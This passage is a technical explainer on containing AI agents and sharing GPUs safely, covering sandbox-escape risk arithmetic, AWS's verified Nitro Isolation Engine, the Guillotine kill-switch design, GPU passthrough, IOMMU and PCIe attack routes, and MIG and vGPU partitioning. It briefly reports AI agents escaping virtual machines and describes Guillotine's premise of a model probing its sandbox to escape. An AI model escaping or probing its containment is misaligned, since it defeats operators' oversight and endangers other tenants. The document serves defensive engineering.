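Trail of Bits recommends a smaller boundary, faster patching and more defences behind the boundary. Removing any device, even a virtual display, takes away code that an attacker could exploit. Quick updates matter because a capable agent can study a published fix, work out the flaw and attack hosts that don't have the fix yet. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) also recommends removing devices and updating quickly. However, patching cannot close a flaw that nobody has reported.

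The further layers are for that case. An operator can give the agent only the network access and credentials its work requires, log and monitor what it does, limit how long it runs, and start each job in a fresh environment. A fresh environment removes any foothold the attacker has built inside the guest, but an attacker who rents one session after another keeps what they have learned and can resume the search.

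### Forty tasks on one host

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage that failure could do. A small calculation combines the two for a shared host.

Suppose a host runs 40 tasks, each in its own sandbox, and an attacker has taken over one of them. Let p be the probability that they escape to the host. If they fail, they hold one task. If they succeed, they can reach all 40, unless the guests encrypt their memory against the host. The expected number of tasks they reach, meaning the average over many such attacks, is:

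(1 − p) × 1 + p × 40 = 1 + 39p

The two values of p below are illustrations, not measurements:

| Escape probability p | Attacks that reach one task | Attacks that reach all 40 | Expected number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 8.8 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 2% | 1.78 |

A tenfold cut in p lowers the expected number by about four-fifths. An operator could get almost the same result by keeping p at 0.2 and running only five tasks on each host, which gives 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. But that takes eight times as many hosts, so a stronger sandbox is usually cheaper.

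Most attacks reach one task and a few reach every task on the machine, so the average of 1.78 does not describe a typical attack. The formula also counts only escapes, so it misses an agent that can crash the host without escaping, as in the Firecracker trial. Such an agent stops all 40 tasks even if p is zero.

### A flaw that every host shares

The formula works for one host. Operators tend to run the same kernel, VMM and settings on all their machines, so escapes on different hosts are unlikely to be independent, as multiplying the result by the number of hosts would assume.

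Suppose an attacker controls one task on each of 100 hosts, perhaps because 100 tenants downloaded the same malicious model, and p is 0.02. If the escapes were independent, the attacker would take over about two hosts, and the chance of losing all 100 would be practically zero. The expected number of compromised tasks would be 100 × 1.78, or 178 of the 4,000.

Now suppose that every escape depends on a single flaw, which the attacker has a 2% chance of finding. The expected total is still 178, so an operator who looks only at the average will see no change. But the attacker now has a 98% chance of keeping only the 100 tasks they started with and a 2% chance of reaching all 4,000.

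Once the attacker can reliably exploit the flaw, the 2% no longer applies. On every unpatched host, p is close to 1, and the expected number of tasks per host rises from 1.78 to almost 40. A large fleet of identical hosts also gives attackers a reason to spend more time looking for a flaw, which raises p before any attack begins. The NVIDIA toolkit came close to this situation because more than a third of cloud environments had the same exploitable step.

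Using different software on different hosts helps only if the products do not share the faulty part. Firecracker and QEMU both run on KVM, so a mix of the two would not protect an operator from a flaw in KVM. Sorting tasks onto separate hosts is more dependable. If the operator keeps unreviewed models like C's off the machines that hold valuable weights like B's, a shared flaw exposes less on each host the attacker can enter, though the attacker may still try to reach the others over the network. Monitoring also helps, because an attacker who has to attack 100 hosts may be detected on the first few.

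### AWS's verified isolation engine

AWS has tried to rule out some of these flaws by mathematical proof. Its Nitro Hypervisor runs the virtual machines of EC2, its computer rental service. For years the hypervisor handled device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features as well as enforcing isolation, which made it too complicated to verify. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers put the code that enforces isolation into a much smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine.

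*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), published when AWS announced the engine, explains that it sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the second-level translation tables. The hypervisor can choose to give host page 58 to tenant C, for example, but only the engine can change C's table. It first checks the hypervisor's request and makes sure nothing from the page's previous owner remains on it. An attacker who breaks out of C's guest into the main hypervisor therefore still needs a flaw in the engine to read tenant D's memory. They could probably stop D's virtual machine, because the hypervisor still controls scheduling.

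AWS's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and checked their proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step mechanically. Unlike tests, which try a limited number of cases, a proof covers every case its model allows. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists four proved properties: no unauthorised party can read or change a guest's private data, each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires, the code never hits a runtime error, and it never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

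The proof defines confidentiality as noninterference. If two copies of a server differ only in a secret key in D's memory, and C cannot tell them apart, then C must still be unable to tell them apart after the engine performs the same operation on both. If an operation wrote a 1 into memory that C can read, but only when D's key began with a 1, C could distinguish the two copies and learn part of the key, so the proof would fail. The definition makes exceptions for information that the rules allow a guest to release.

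The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. In December 2025 Mulligan described about 260,000 lines of models and proofs covering "all operations". In a 2026 conference talk, Becker, Chong and colleagues put the total at about 330,000 lines and described the coverage more precisely. The proof covers the main operations for managing virtual machines, control of their power state, and part of the handling of memory faults. The team still has to add PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers device signals to guests. GPUs are usually attached through PCI, so this gap matters for AI tasks that need a GPU.

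Even within that scope, the result depends on assumptions. Saidi notes that the Rust compiler must translate the code correctly and that the hardware must work as intended. A hardware fault such as L1 Terminal Fault, in which the chip briefly ignored the second-level table, would break the hardware assumption even though the proof remained valid. The seL4 operating-system kernel helped to inspire AWS's work, and its developers similarly accept in *What the Proofs Assume* that mathematical proof offers no absolute guarantees about the physical world.

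Columbia Engineering announced a verified version of KVM, called SeKVM, in 2021, but AWS's engine is the first of its kind in a commercial cloud. It is always on for machines with Graviton5, AWS's latest general-purpose processor, and AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Their inspection would be valuable because a computer can check that a proof is valid but not that the specification requires the right things. The engine separates only the virtual machines that AWS rents out. If a customer puts several tenants' containers inside one of them, only the customer's own sandbox separates those tenants.

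### Guillotine's separate hardware

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a more drastic design. It assumes that the attacker is the AI model itself, which may be capable of catastrophic harm and will study its sandbox for a way out. An ordinary hypervisor shares cores and caches with its guests, so side channels can reveal details of how it works. Guillotine gives the hypervisor its own cores and memory. The model runs on separate cores with no wires to the hypervisor's memory, so the design does not need second-level tables to keep the model out.

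The hypervisor's cores can pause a model core, read its memory and registers, run it one instruction at a time, wipe its caches or cut its power. They can also stop the model from adding executable code after it starts, which is meant to keep it from rewriting itself.

A model core never operates a device directly, not even a GPU. It leaves a request in a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request, operates the device and returns the result. This resembles the virtio queues that Firecracker uses for disks and network cards, but it extends to every device and keeps a record of every exchange. A separate detector looks for misbehaviour in that record. If it raises an alarm, the system can move to a stricter isolation level:

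| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It can use the inputs and outputs it has permission for |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts these channels or logs more |
| Severed | It loses all its channels but stays powered on for inspection |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them |
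| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware |

Software can tighten the isolation but not loosen it. Three of the seven human administrators can also tighten it, but loosening it requires five. The system also goes offline if the hypervisor cores and the administrators' console lose contact. These rules favour safety over availability. On a server with several tenants, applying any of the last three isolation levels because of one suspect task would stop every tenant's work.

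Guillotine is a design without a prototype or performance measurements, and it needs processors that no one sells. Examining every GPU request would probably slow down AI work, by an amount that depends on how often the model contacts the GPU. The ban on new executable code would also mean that tenant D, whose agent writes and runs programs, needs a separate machine for those programs. The milder responses depend on the detector, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box. If it misses an escape attempt, the administrators may not know to pull the cables.

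Mickens and colleagues also want developers to verify the hypervisor formally, but acknowledge that this takes a lot of labour. AWS's work on its engine runs to 330,000 lines, and the proof is still incomplete. AI may reduce the work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses AI agents to verify xv6, a simple teaching operating system, although that is still a long way from verifying a hypervisor and new hardware together.

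The model's owner would bear the cost but gain little from the extra containment if a rival does without it. Mickens and colleagues therefore call for laws that require Guillotine-style hypervisors for models posing systemic risks, and for inspectors to visit data centres and check the hardware and kill switches. As an incentive, they suggest reducing a company's legal liability for harm its model causes if the company followed the rules.

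## Giving a whole GPU to a micro-VM

A GPU's DMA requests bypass the second-level table that keeps one tenant out of another's memory. Fly.io, a cloud company that rented out GPUs inside micro-VMs, called a GPU "just about the worst case hardware peripheral" in *We Were Wrong About GPUs* (February 2025). A GPU moves large amounts of data in and out of main memory, runs whatever program the customer chooses, and in common configurations exchanges data with other GPUs.

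A GPU also runs firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, on small processors that the host's kernel does not manage. The GPU's driver is far larger than a driver for a virtual disk. Imitating a GPU in software, as a VMM does with a disk, would lose the speed that people buy it for. Operators therefore use passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of the physical device.

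### From the host's driver to the guest's

On Linux, passthrough relies on VFIO (Virtual Function I/O), a part of the kernel that lets an ordinary program, here the VMM, operate a device within limits set by the IOMMU. Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes the procedure, in which the operator first detaches the GPU from the host's normal driver and attaches it to a stand-in driver called vfio-pci. The stand-in reserves the GPU for a guest without using it. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* tells operators to remove NVIDIA's drivers from the host entirely, because they interfere with this step.

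The operator next has to deal with the GPU's IOMMU group, the smallest set of devices that the hardware can isolate from all others. The group may contain only the GPU, or several neighbouring devices as well. VFIO only hands over whole groups, so if any device in the group still has an active host driver, VFIO blocks access to all of them.

The VMM then passes VFIO a mapping from guest addresses to host memory, and the kernel writes it into the IOMMU's tables. The memory has to stay in place because the GPU may use any of it at any time and usually cannot wait for the kernel to supply a missing page. In an early passthrough prototype, Firecracker's developers therefore allocated all of the guest's memory at boot. An operator who does this can no longer promise guests more memory in total than the machine has.

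A GPU's control registers, which a driver uses to send it commands, appear to the CPU as a range of physical addresses. KVM adds that range to the guest's second-level table, so the guest's driver can write to the registers without causing an exit. The VMM keeps control of a small, separate region that identifies the device and sets the location of its address ranges.

Interrupts need redirecting too. A modern device raises an interrupt by writing a short message to a special address, so a hostile device could send the host false interrupts. The IOMMU checks and redirects each message, and KVM then raises the interrupt inside the right guest.

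The guest's kernel now finds what looks like an ordinary GPU and loads NVIDIA's driver for it. The VMM reads every request the guest makes to a virtual disk, but it does not see the commands the guest now sends to the GPU. When the task ends, the host's kernel removes the memory mappings, and the host resets the GPU before giving it to anyone else.

### One request through the IOMMU

Suppose the operator of the example server gives all of GPU 7 to tenant C, while tenant D's agent makes do with the CPU. As before, the invented pages hold 100 bytes and C's guest has ten of them, numbered 0 to 9. Guest page 3 is in host page 58, and guest page 4 is in host page 12. C's driver tells the GPU to read 100 bytes starting at address 342:

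| Part of the request | Entry in the IOMMU's table for GPU 7 | Host memory the GPU reads |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 342 to 399 | Page 3 leads to host page 58 | Bytes 5842 to 5899 |
| Bytes 400 to 441 | Page 4 leads to host page 12 | Bytes 1200 to 1241 |

The request looks continuous to the GPU even though the data comes from two separate places.

Suppose the attacker controls C's guest kernel and knows that D's data is in host page 91. They order the GPU to read from address 9142. The IOMMU looks up page 91 in GPU 7's table, which ends at page 9. It finds no entry, so it refuses the request and records a fault, and the GPU gets an error instead of D's data. Some IBM POWER systems also cut off the device after such a request.

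The check protects other guests but not C's own, because GPU 7 can reach all of C's memory, including its kernel. A program that can misdirect the GPU may therefore be able to take over C's guest. The check works only if the IOMMU is on. VFIO has a mode, labelled "unsafe", for machines without an IOMMU, and a GPU passed through in that mode could read and write any memory on the host.

### GPUs behind the same switch

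Devices connect to the CPU through PCI Express (PCIe). A server with eight GPUs usually has PCIe switches, each of which joins several devices to one connection. The IOMMU sits on the CPU's side of the switch, so it can check only the requests that reach it.

Suppose GPUs 6 and 7 share a switch, B has GPU 6, C has GPU 7, and part of GPU 6's memory is mapped to addresses 70,000 to 79,999. The attacker in C makes GPU 7 write to address 70,500. Because that address belongs to GPU 6, the switch may send the write directly there, bypassing the IOMMU. The attacker could then alter B's model while it runs, and the IOMMU would not record the write.

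A PCIe feature called Access Control Services (ACS) closes this route. With the right settings, the switch sends the request up to the CPU first. The IOMMU finds no entry for address 70,500 in GPU 7's table and blocks the request. NVIDIA's guide includes ACS in its required hardware settings for this reason.

If the switch lacks ACS, Linux puts all the devices behind it into one group, and they must all go to the same virtual machine. The operator of the example server would then have to move either B or C to other GPUs. A group can also include extra devices because one card contains several devices with a private route between them, or because an older kind of bridge makes all the devices behind it look like a single sender.

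Address Translation Services lets a device request a translation from the IOMMU, store it, and mark later requests as already translated. This saves time, but the hardware accepts that mark without checking the address again, so an operator who worries about compromised GPU firmware has good reason to turn the feature off.

Direct transfers are useful when both GPUs belong to one tenant. A's training job on GPUs 0 to 3 would run faster if those GPUs could exchange results without going through the CPU. In a 2025 talk reported by the open-source infrastructure publication Superuser, NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser described copying the host's PCIe layout into the guest so that the guest's drivers can find these fast routes. This is reasonable as long as every device on the route belongs to that tenant. PCIe settings do not govern NVLink, so Red Hat treats the links between GPUs as a separate layer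 that the operator must partition.

### What may survive a reset

On an ordinary host, the operator's driver can wipe GPU memory before giving it to the next program. With passthrough, the driver belongs to the guest, and the next tenant may have changed it to skip the wipe. The operator therefore has to make sure the memory is clean before that guest starts.

The host can request a GPU reset through VFIO, but the GPU's hardware and firmware determine what the reset clears. A cautious operator can start a small trusted guest between tenants to overwrite the GPU's memory. They can also test the reset by filling the memory with a known pattern, resetting the GPU and checking from a new guest whether the pattern remains. A clean result applies only to the GPU model, firmware version and type of reset tested.

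Akamai's *Known limitations you may encounter with NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell* warns cloud customers that deleting a GPU machine may take several minutes, partly because of hardware clean-up. This suggests that Akamai does some cleaning, but doesn't show how thorough it is.

Firmware is harder to deal with. The driver loads some of it each time the driver starts, and a reset normally discards that part. The rest stays in storage on the card even when the power is off. An attacker who could rewrite this stored firmware would still have a foothold after the operator had deleted the virtual machine, reset the GPU and given it to the next tenant.

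Bill Demirkapi demonstrated something close to this at the DEF CON 33 security conference. According to conference-intel's *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, he rented whole servers from GPU cloud providers and planted backdoors in the start-up firmware of PCI devices, which survived reinstallation of the operating system. He also had access to each server's motherboard firmware and management controller. A guest with one GPU has much less to attack, and his demonstration does not establish that such a guest could rewrite the firmware of a current NVIDIA card. Stealthium's *GPUs, the next frontier for*, slides linked to a security vendor, asserts that a GPU compromise can survive reboots and wipes. It recommends attestation, a signed hardware statement of the firmware a device is running, which an operator can compare with the expected version between tenants.

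### Kata Containers

Most AI operators do not start virtual machines by hand. They use Kubernetes, a system that places containers on the machines of a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. Kata Containers puts each pod into its own small virtual machine, and its documentation traces how a GPU gets there:

1. NVIDIA's GPU Operator attaches the machine's GPUs to vfio-pci and tells Kubernetes how many are available.
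2. The tenant submits a description of a pod that requests a GPU and names a Kata configuration.
3. Kubernetes chooses a machine and reserves one of its GPUs.
4. Kata looks up the reserved GPU's address and starts QEMU with the GPU already attached.
5. A start-up program in the guest finds the GPU, loads NVIDIA's driver and creates the files through which programs use it.
6. Kata's agent in the guest starts the container and gives it those files and NVIDIA's libraries.

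The tenant's program can then use the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, as it would in any other container. The guest's builders start from a full Ubuntu system and compile the driver for Kata's kernel. They keep the guest small by copying over only the files they need.

A micro-VM confines an attack through a toolkit flaw like NVIDIAScape only if the host does not process the tenant's image. Kata's reference deployment meets that condition because the guest runs NVIDIA's toolkit and downloads the container image. The host still has to read the pod's description, so operators need to treat it as hostile input.

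NVIDIA supports a much narrower range of configurations than the technology allows. Its guide requires all the GPUs on a machine to go to one Kata virtual machine. Kata's own documentation lists one GPU per pod as a supported mode for confidential computing. It also lists a mode for several GPUs, but the example uses all eight. Tenant A, with four GPUs, fits neither. An operator who wants NVIDIA's support should plan on one tenant per machine, so the tenants on the example server would need four machines.

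### Which VMMs can take a GPU

| VMM | Passthrough in the VMM itself | GPU support through Kata |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Yes | No |
| StratoVirt | Yes | No |
| Firecracker | Proposed in 2026 | No |

The right-hand column follows Kata Containers' *Hypervisors*, which also lists Dragonball, a VMM from the Chinese company Ant Group, as having no GPU support. A "no" in that column means only that Kata has not integrated GPU support with that VMM. Cloud Hypervisor has instructions for passing physical devices to its guests, and openEuler's *StratoVirt VFIO User Guide* gives instructions for doing the same with StratoVirt.

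Firecracker's developers aim to support passthrough of at least one physical GPU as part of the PCI work that began to appear in version 1.13, according to the project's design notes. ShadowCurse (2026), a contributor to the project, submitted code for passthrough in April and May, but the proposal was still open on 12 June. Version 1.16, released that month, includes a preview of adding devices to a running guest, which covers virtual disks, memory and network cards, according to its release notes. Operators should treat Firecracker as a VMM for CPU tasks until a release includes the passthrough code.

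Even then, a Firecracker guest with a GPU would lose some of Firecracker's advantages. The proposal forbids snapshots, because the VMM cannot read or restore the state inside a physical device. A service could not clone a prepared GPU session in milliseconds or save an idle one to disk. The jailer's filter would have to permit more system calls. The tests submitted with the code use a fast disk, so they may miss problems specific to GPUs.

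For now, Kata runs GPU tenants on QEMU, the VMM that Trail of Bits's agent escaped from, though in a leaner configuration. Cloud Hypervisor is the better starting point for an operator whose engineers can connect it themselves.

Docker is trying the method for coding agents on single machines. The feature is experimental and needs a GPU that nothing else is using, according to Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*. The driver's kernel modules must match the sandbox's kernel exactly, so users have to rebuild a bundle of driver files after each Docker Sandboxes upgrade.

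### How gVisor forwards driver calls

gVisor leaves the GPU's driver on the host and puts a checkpoint in front of it. A program normally controls an NVIDIA GPU by opening special device files and sending numbered commands to them. Inside gVisor, the Sentry supplies its own versions of these files through a component called nvproxy.

When a program sends a command, the Sentry checks it against a list of permitted commands. gVisor keeps a separate list for each supported version of NVIDIA's driver, because the commands change between versions. If the command is on the list, the Sentry copies its parameters out of the program's memory and calls the host's driver, as gVisor's *GPU Support* explains. It rejects unlisted commands, so an attacker cannot use them to reach a flaw in the host's driver.

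The Sentry does not inspect the GPU's calculations. Once the driver has set up a program's access, the program sends most of its work to the GPU through shared memory, without a system call. Checking each piece of work would be slow and require the Sentry to understand what the GPU code does.

gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design proposal, explicitly excludes any isolation between GPU tasks beyond what the driver and hardware already provide. The first version was also narrow. In June 2023, gVisor's developers had tested only some PyTorch tasks on four models of GPU. It now supports a wide range of CUDA programs, including language models, as well as video encoding and some graphics.

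### What each design leaves exposed

| | Passthrough to a virtual machine | gVisor with nvproxy |
|---|---|---|
| Where NVIDIA's kernel driver runs | In the tenant's guest | On the host, shared by all tenants |
| What a driver flaw can give an attacker | The guest they already control | Possibly the host and every task on it |
| Who can operate the GPU's control registers | The guest's kernel | Mainly the host's driver |
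| What limits the GPU's access to main memory | The IOMMU | The host's driver, which sets up the GPU's own page tables |
| Smallest share of a GPU per task | Normally one whole GPU | Several tasks can use one GPU |

In 2025 Valentina Palmiotti and Samuel Lovejoy of IBM presented an exploit for NVIDIA's kernel driver that let them escape a container and attack other tenants, according to conference-intel's *CUDA de Grâce*. In a guest with its own GPU, the same exploit would have taken over only the guest's kernel. Under gVisor, it would have worked only if the commands it used were on the permitted list. Such a list keeps attackers from reaching flaws in rarely used commands, but it has to permit every command that ordinary AI programs need.

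Passthrough exposes the device more, because an attacker who controls a guest's kernel can write almost any value to the GPU's registers and look for flaws in its firmware, with no operator software in between. The IOMMU limits what a compromised GPU can do to main memory, but it can't repair the GPU for the next tenant. Daytona, which sells sandboxes with one whole GPU each, asserts that no sandbox can observe or interfere with another's GPU workload. This is a fair description of the GPU's processor and memory while a task is running, but it leaves out shared switches and the risk from the card's previous tenants.

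Passthrough is the stronger choice for tenants who do not trust each other, because a flaw in NVIDIA's large driver no longer endangers the host. Attacking the firmware is probably harder than attacking the driver, and an operator can check the firmware between tenants. gVisor suits an operator whose tasks are each too small to justify a whole GPU, or whose rented machines do not allow passthrough. It is still safer than an ordinary container that can send the host's driver any command.

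### Fly.io's GPU machines

Fly.io is one of the few companies to have publicly described its experience of giving whole GPUs to micro-VMs. It runs customers' containers in micro-VMs on its own servers, normally with Firecracker. When it began work on GPUs in 2022, it chose Cloud Hypervisor for GPU workloads because that VMM is similar to Firecracker and supports passthrough.

Fly.io says its security team was frightened of GPUs, and the company took two expensive precautions. It put GPUs on dedicated servers, so that an attacker who escaped through a GPU would not be on a server with ordinary customers. Only customers who needed a GPU could use those servers, and each server had a limited number of GPUs, so much of its other capacity sat unused. Fly.io also paid two outside firms, Atredis and Tetrel, for large security assessments.

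NVIDIA's software caused more delay. NVIDIA recommended a standard Kubernetes cluster, where all GPU customers would have shared one Linux kernel. QEMU would have worked too, but Fly.io wanted machines that start in milliseconds. Its engineers spent months trying to make NVIDIA's host drivers offer parts of a GPU to Cloud Hypervisor, and at one point edited the closed-source driver's binary to make it treat Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU. They failed, so customers could rent only whole GPUs, and Fly.io never got to test whether they would rent cheaper fractions of one.

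Matthew Braun, the company's director of security, presented the lessons at a conference in July 2025. In *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (Braun, 2025), he promised the assessments' conclusions and an account of PCIe threats. conference-intel's summary of the talk, published under the same title, mentions attacks by one PCIe device on another, and firmware that persists from one customer to the next. It also reports that Fly.io found NVLink cables that data-centre staff had installed without authorisation. An operator could configure the IOMMU and ACS perfectly and still miss such a cable, so someone has to physically inspect the machines.

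By February 2025 Fly.io had concluded that its GPU product was not paying off. It mainly blamed the market, because most developers wanted to send prompts to a language model rather than manage a GPU, and customers doing serious AI work wanted large clusters. Security had slowed the company by perhaps a couple of months, and it was glad it had not weakened its isolation to move faster. In *GPU migration*, a post on the company's forum, a customer who had built a document-processing service on these machines reported an email that set 31 July 2026 as the end date for Fly.io's GPUs.

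## Dividing one GPU among several tasks

Fly.io could rent out only whole GPUs, but many AI tasks need much less than one. On the example server, tenants C and D each run a small model on GPU 7. The operator can let them take turns on the whole chip, let them run on it at the same time, or divide its hardware between them. The operator must also decide whether the tenants share one NVIDIA driver on the host or each load their own inside a guest.

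### Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service

A program that uses a GPU gets a context there, much as a program on a CPU gets a process. Each context has its own address space and its own place in the GPU's schedule, according to *Concepts*, part of NVIDIA's MIG manual. In time-slicing, the GPU runs one context for a short period, then switches to the next. If two contexts share the GPU and both are busy, each gets about half the time. If one is idle, the other can use the whole chip.

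The GPU's page tables keep C's programs out of D's memory, but time-slicing reserves no memory for either tenant, so D's model fails to load if C's server has already filled the GPU's memory. The tenants also share the GPU's caches and depend on the same driver in the host's kernel. An ordinary program error usually ends only the context that caused it, but an error that forces a GPU reset stops every tenant's work.

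Time-slicing wastes capacity when a task is too small to fill the chip during its turn. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) avoids this by letting up to 48 programs run at once, each in its own address space. The operator can limit a program to a percentage of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the GPU's groups of arithmetic units, but this does not reserve particular SMs for it. The programs share the scheduling hardware, caches, memory capacity and memory bandwidth.

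MPS does not isolate errors, so a fault in C's program can also stop D's. NVIDIA describes MPS as a tool for cooperating programs, such as the parts of one large scientific calculation, though some operators use it for unrelated programs. MPS would suit several processes that belong to tenant A, but it is a poor choice for C and D, who don't trust each other.

### How MIG divides the hardware

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each task its own part of the chip. NVIDIA introduced it with the Ampere generation of GPUs and offers it on the later Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. MIG divides the GPU into eight memory slices and seven compute slices. A memory slice is about an eighth of the GPU's memory, with the matching memory controllers and part of the L2 cache, the large cache that all the streaming multiprocessors (SMs) normally share. A compute slice is about a seventh of the SMs available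 in MIG mode.

The operator combines slices of both kinds into a GPU instance, which programs use as a smaller GPU. The instance also gets its own copy engines, the circuits that carry out DMA. Because each memory slice has its own controllers and cache, heavy reading by C does not use up D's memory bandwidth or push D's data out of the L2 cache.

NVIDIA offers instances only in fixed sizes. Their names give the number of compute slices and then the memory, so 3g.40gb has three compute slices and 40 GB. The main sizes on an 80 GB A100 are:

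| Instance | Compute slices | Memory slices | Memory | Most that fit on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.10gb | 1 | 1 | 10 GB | 7 |
| 2g.20gb | 2 | 2 | 20 GB | 3 |
| 3g.40gb | 3 | 4 | 40 GB | 2 |
| 4g.40gb | 4 | 4 | 40 GB | 1 |
| 7g.80gb | 7 | 8 | 80 GB | 1 |

If the operator divides this GPU among seven tenants, each gets a 1g.10gb instance with a seventh of the compute units and an eighth of the memory, bandwidth and L2 cache. The seven instances use 70 GB. The last 10 GB stays idle because no compute slice is left to go with it.

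A language model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB if each parameter takes two bytes, so it does not fit in 10 GB. At one byte per parameter it takes 7 GB, which leaves 3 GB for users' conversations and working space. NVIDIA also offers a small instance with 20 GB, but four of these use all 80 GB of the GPU's memory and leave three compute slices idle.

C and D could divide GPU 7 without waste, with a 3g.40gb instance for C and a 4g.40gb instance for D. NVIDIA's drivers did not allow that combination before release R510.

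The operator can change the division only while the GPU is idle. Each instance occupies a particular position on the chip, so deleting instances can leave free slices in places where a larger instance won't fit. On the A100, a 1g.10gb instance normally has no video decoder, and the operator can add one to only a single instance of that size per GPU.

MIG's second level of division can mislead an operator. It splits a GPU instance into compute instances, which have their own SMs but share the GPU instance's memory and copy engines. Four compute instances inside one 4g.40gb instance would all use the same 40 GB. This may suit four tasks from one tenant, but tenants who don't trust each other need separate GPU instances.

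### What MIG leaves in common

NVIDIA advertises MIG instances as "fully isolated", each with its own memory, cache and compute cores, and this is accurate for those parts. However, all the instances on a GPU share its connection to the host, power supply, cooling and firmware, and resetting the whole GPU interrupts every instance. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* therefore overstates the isolation when it tells customers that a workload on one instance cannot affect a workload on another.

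*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identifies a single limited pool of hardware counters as another shared part of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a module that joins an Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and the counters record how often it reads each region. By default, the driver moves the page into the GPU's own memory after 256 reads.

To test whether MIG divides this pool, the researchers had one process read a page almost often enough to move it. After a second process had read about 360 to 380 other pages, the first process's page usually failed to move on schedule, because the hardware had given its counter to another page. The result was the same when the two processes ran in separate MIG instances. One tenant's activity can therefore change what another tenant observes, and the researchers went on to build attacks that use this effect.

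### One GPU for several virtual machines

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) lets several guests share one GPU, each with its own copy of the driver. A program on the host divides the GPU's memory and gives each guest what looks like its own GPU.

In the original form of vGPU, guests take turns on the GPU's compute units. NVIDIA describes a 40 GB A100 shared by as many as ten guests with 4 GB each. Unlike ordinary time-slicing, vGPU gives each guest a fixed amount of memory, so one guest cannot take another's share. The guests still use the same caches and compute units, and the scheduler can give an idle guest's time to a busy one.

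vGPU can also give each guest a MIG instance. This is the strongest way to share one NVIDIA GPU, because each tenant then has a separate kernel and driver as well as separate memory, L2 cache and SMs. An attacker who exploits the driver in C's guest would still need a flaw in the GPU itself, its firmware, the hypervisor or the VMM, or NVIDIA's vGPU software on the host to reach D. That last item is the price of sharing. It is privileged code that handles requests from hostile guests, and an operator who passes through a whole GPU does not need it.

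AMD and Intel use Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV), a PCI Express (PCIe) standard, to share some of their data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's vGPU software also uses it on recent GPUs. The device appears as one physical function, which the host controls, and several virtual functions for guests. Each virtual function has its own identity on the PCIe connection, so the IOMMU can keep a separate address table for each, as it does for whole devices. The operator can then use VFIO to pass each virtual function to a guest.

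SR-IOV does not specify how a GPU divides its hardware. Two virtual functions may have separate memory but share caches and take turns on the same arithmetic units. An operator therefore has to check which hardware they share on each GPU model.

### Where MIG and virtual machines do not combine

A MIG instance is not a PCIe device, so VFIO alone cannot pass one to a guest. An operator without vGPU software can pass the whole GPU to a single guest and divide it there with MIG. All the containers in that guest share its kernel and driver. This is a reasonable way to keep one tenant's tasks from slowing each other down, but if two tenants share the guest, there is no virtual machine boundary between them.

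Operators can also give MIG instances directly to containers on the host. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* recommends this for tasks that need predictable, isolated resources. The hardware is divided in the same way, but the containers share the host's kernel and NVIDIA driver. An attacker who exploits the driver can bypass MIG, because the driver sets up the instances.

On Grace Hopper, tenants who share a GPU have to accept this weaker arrangement. Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2026) explain that NVIDIA's vGPU software does not support Arm processors, so a MIG instance inside a container is the strongest separation available. A new software release could remove this limit, so operators should check the list of supported hardware for the release they plan to install. Until that list includes Arm, tenants who need separate kernels should not share one of these GPUs.

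The table compares the methods. "Host" in the last column means that a driver flaw may expose every tenant on the machine.

| Method | Memory | Caches | Compute units | Faults | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate addresses, no reserved amount | Shared | Shared in turn | Partly contained | Host |
| MPS | Separate addresses, no reserved amount | Shared | Shared at the same time, with optional limits | Can spread to other programs | Host |
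| MIG with containers | Separate, fixed amount | L2 divided | Separate | Contained, except those that affect the whole chip | Host |
| vGPU by time | Separate, fixed amount | Shared | Shared in turn | Partly contained | One per guest, plus vGPU software on the host |
| vGPU with MIG | Separate, fixed amount | L2 divided | Separate | Contained, except those that affect the whole chip | One per guest, plus vGPU software on the host |
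| SR-IOV on AMD and Intel GPUs | Normally a separate, fixed amount | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | One per guest, plus a driver on the host |

### Many users of one model

The most common way to share a GPU is to serve many users from one process, without any of these divisions. When thousands of people use a chatbot, each process serves many of them with a single copy of the model. The GPU reads the model's weights from memory once and applies them to a batch of users' tokens. Sharing one copy of a 14 GB model among 48 users takes 14 GB for the weights instead of the 672 GB needed for separate copies, plus space for the users' conversations.

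AWS began offering this kind of sharing through Lambda in November 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Now Runs GPU Inference with 48 Concurrent Invocations* (2026) reports that up to 48 invocations (single calls to a customer's function) can share one model on each GPU. AWS supplies ready-made images with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models.

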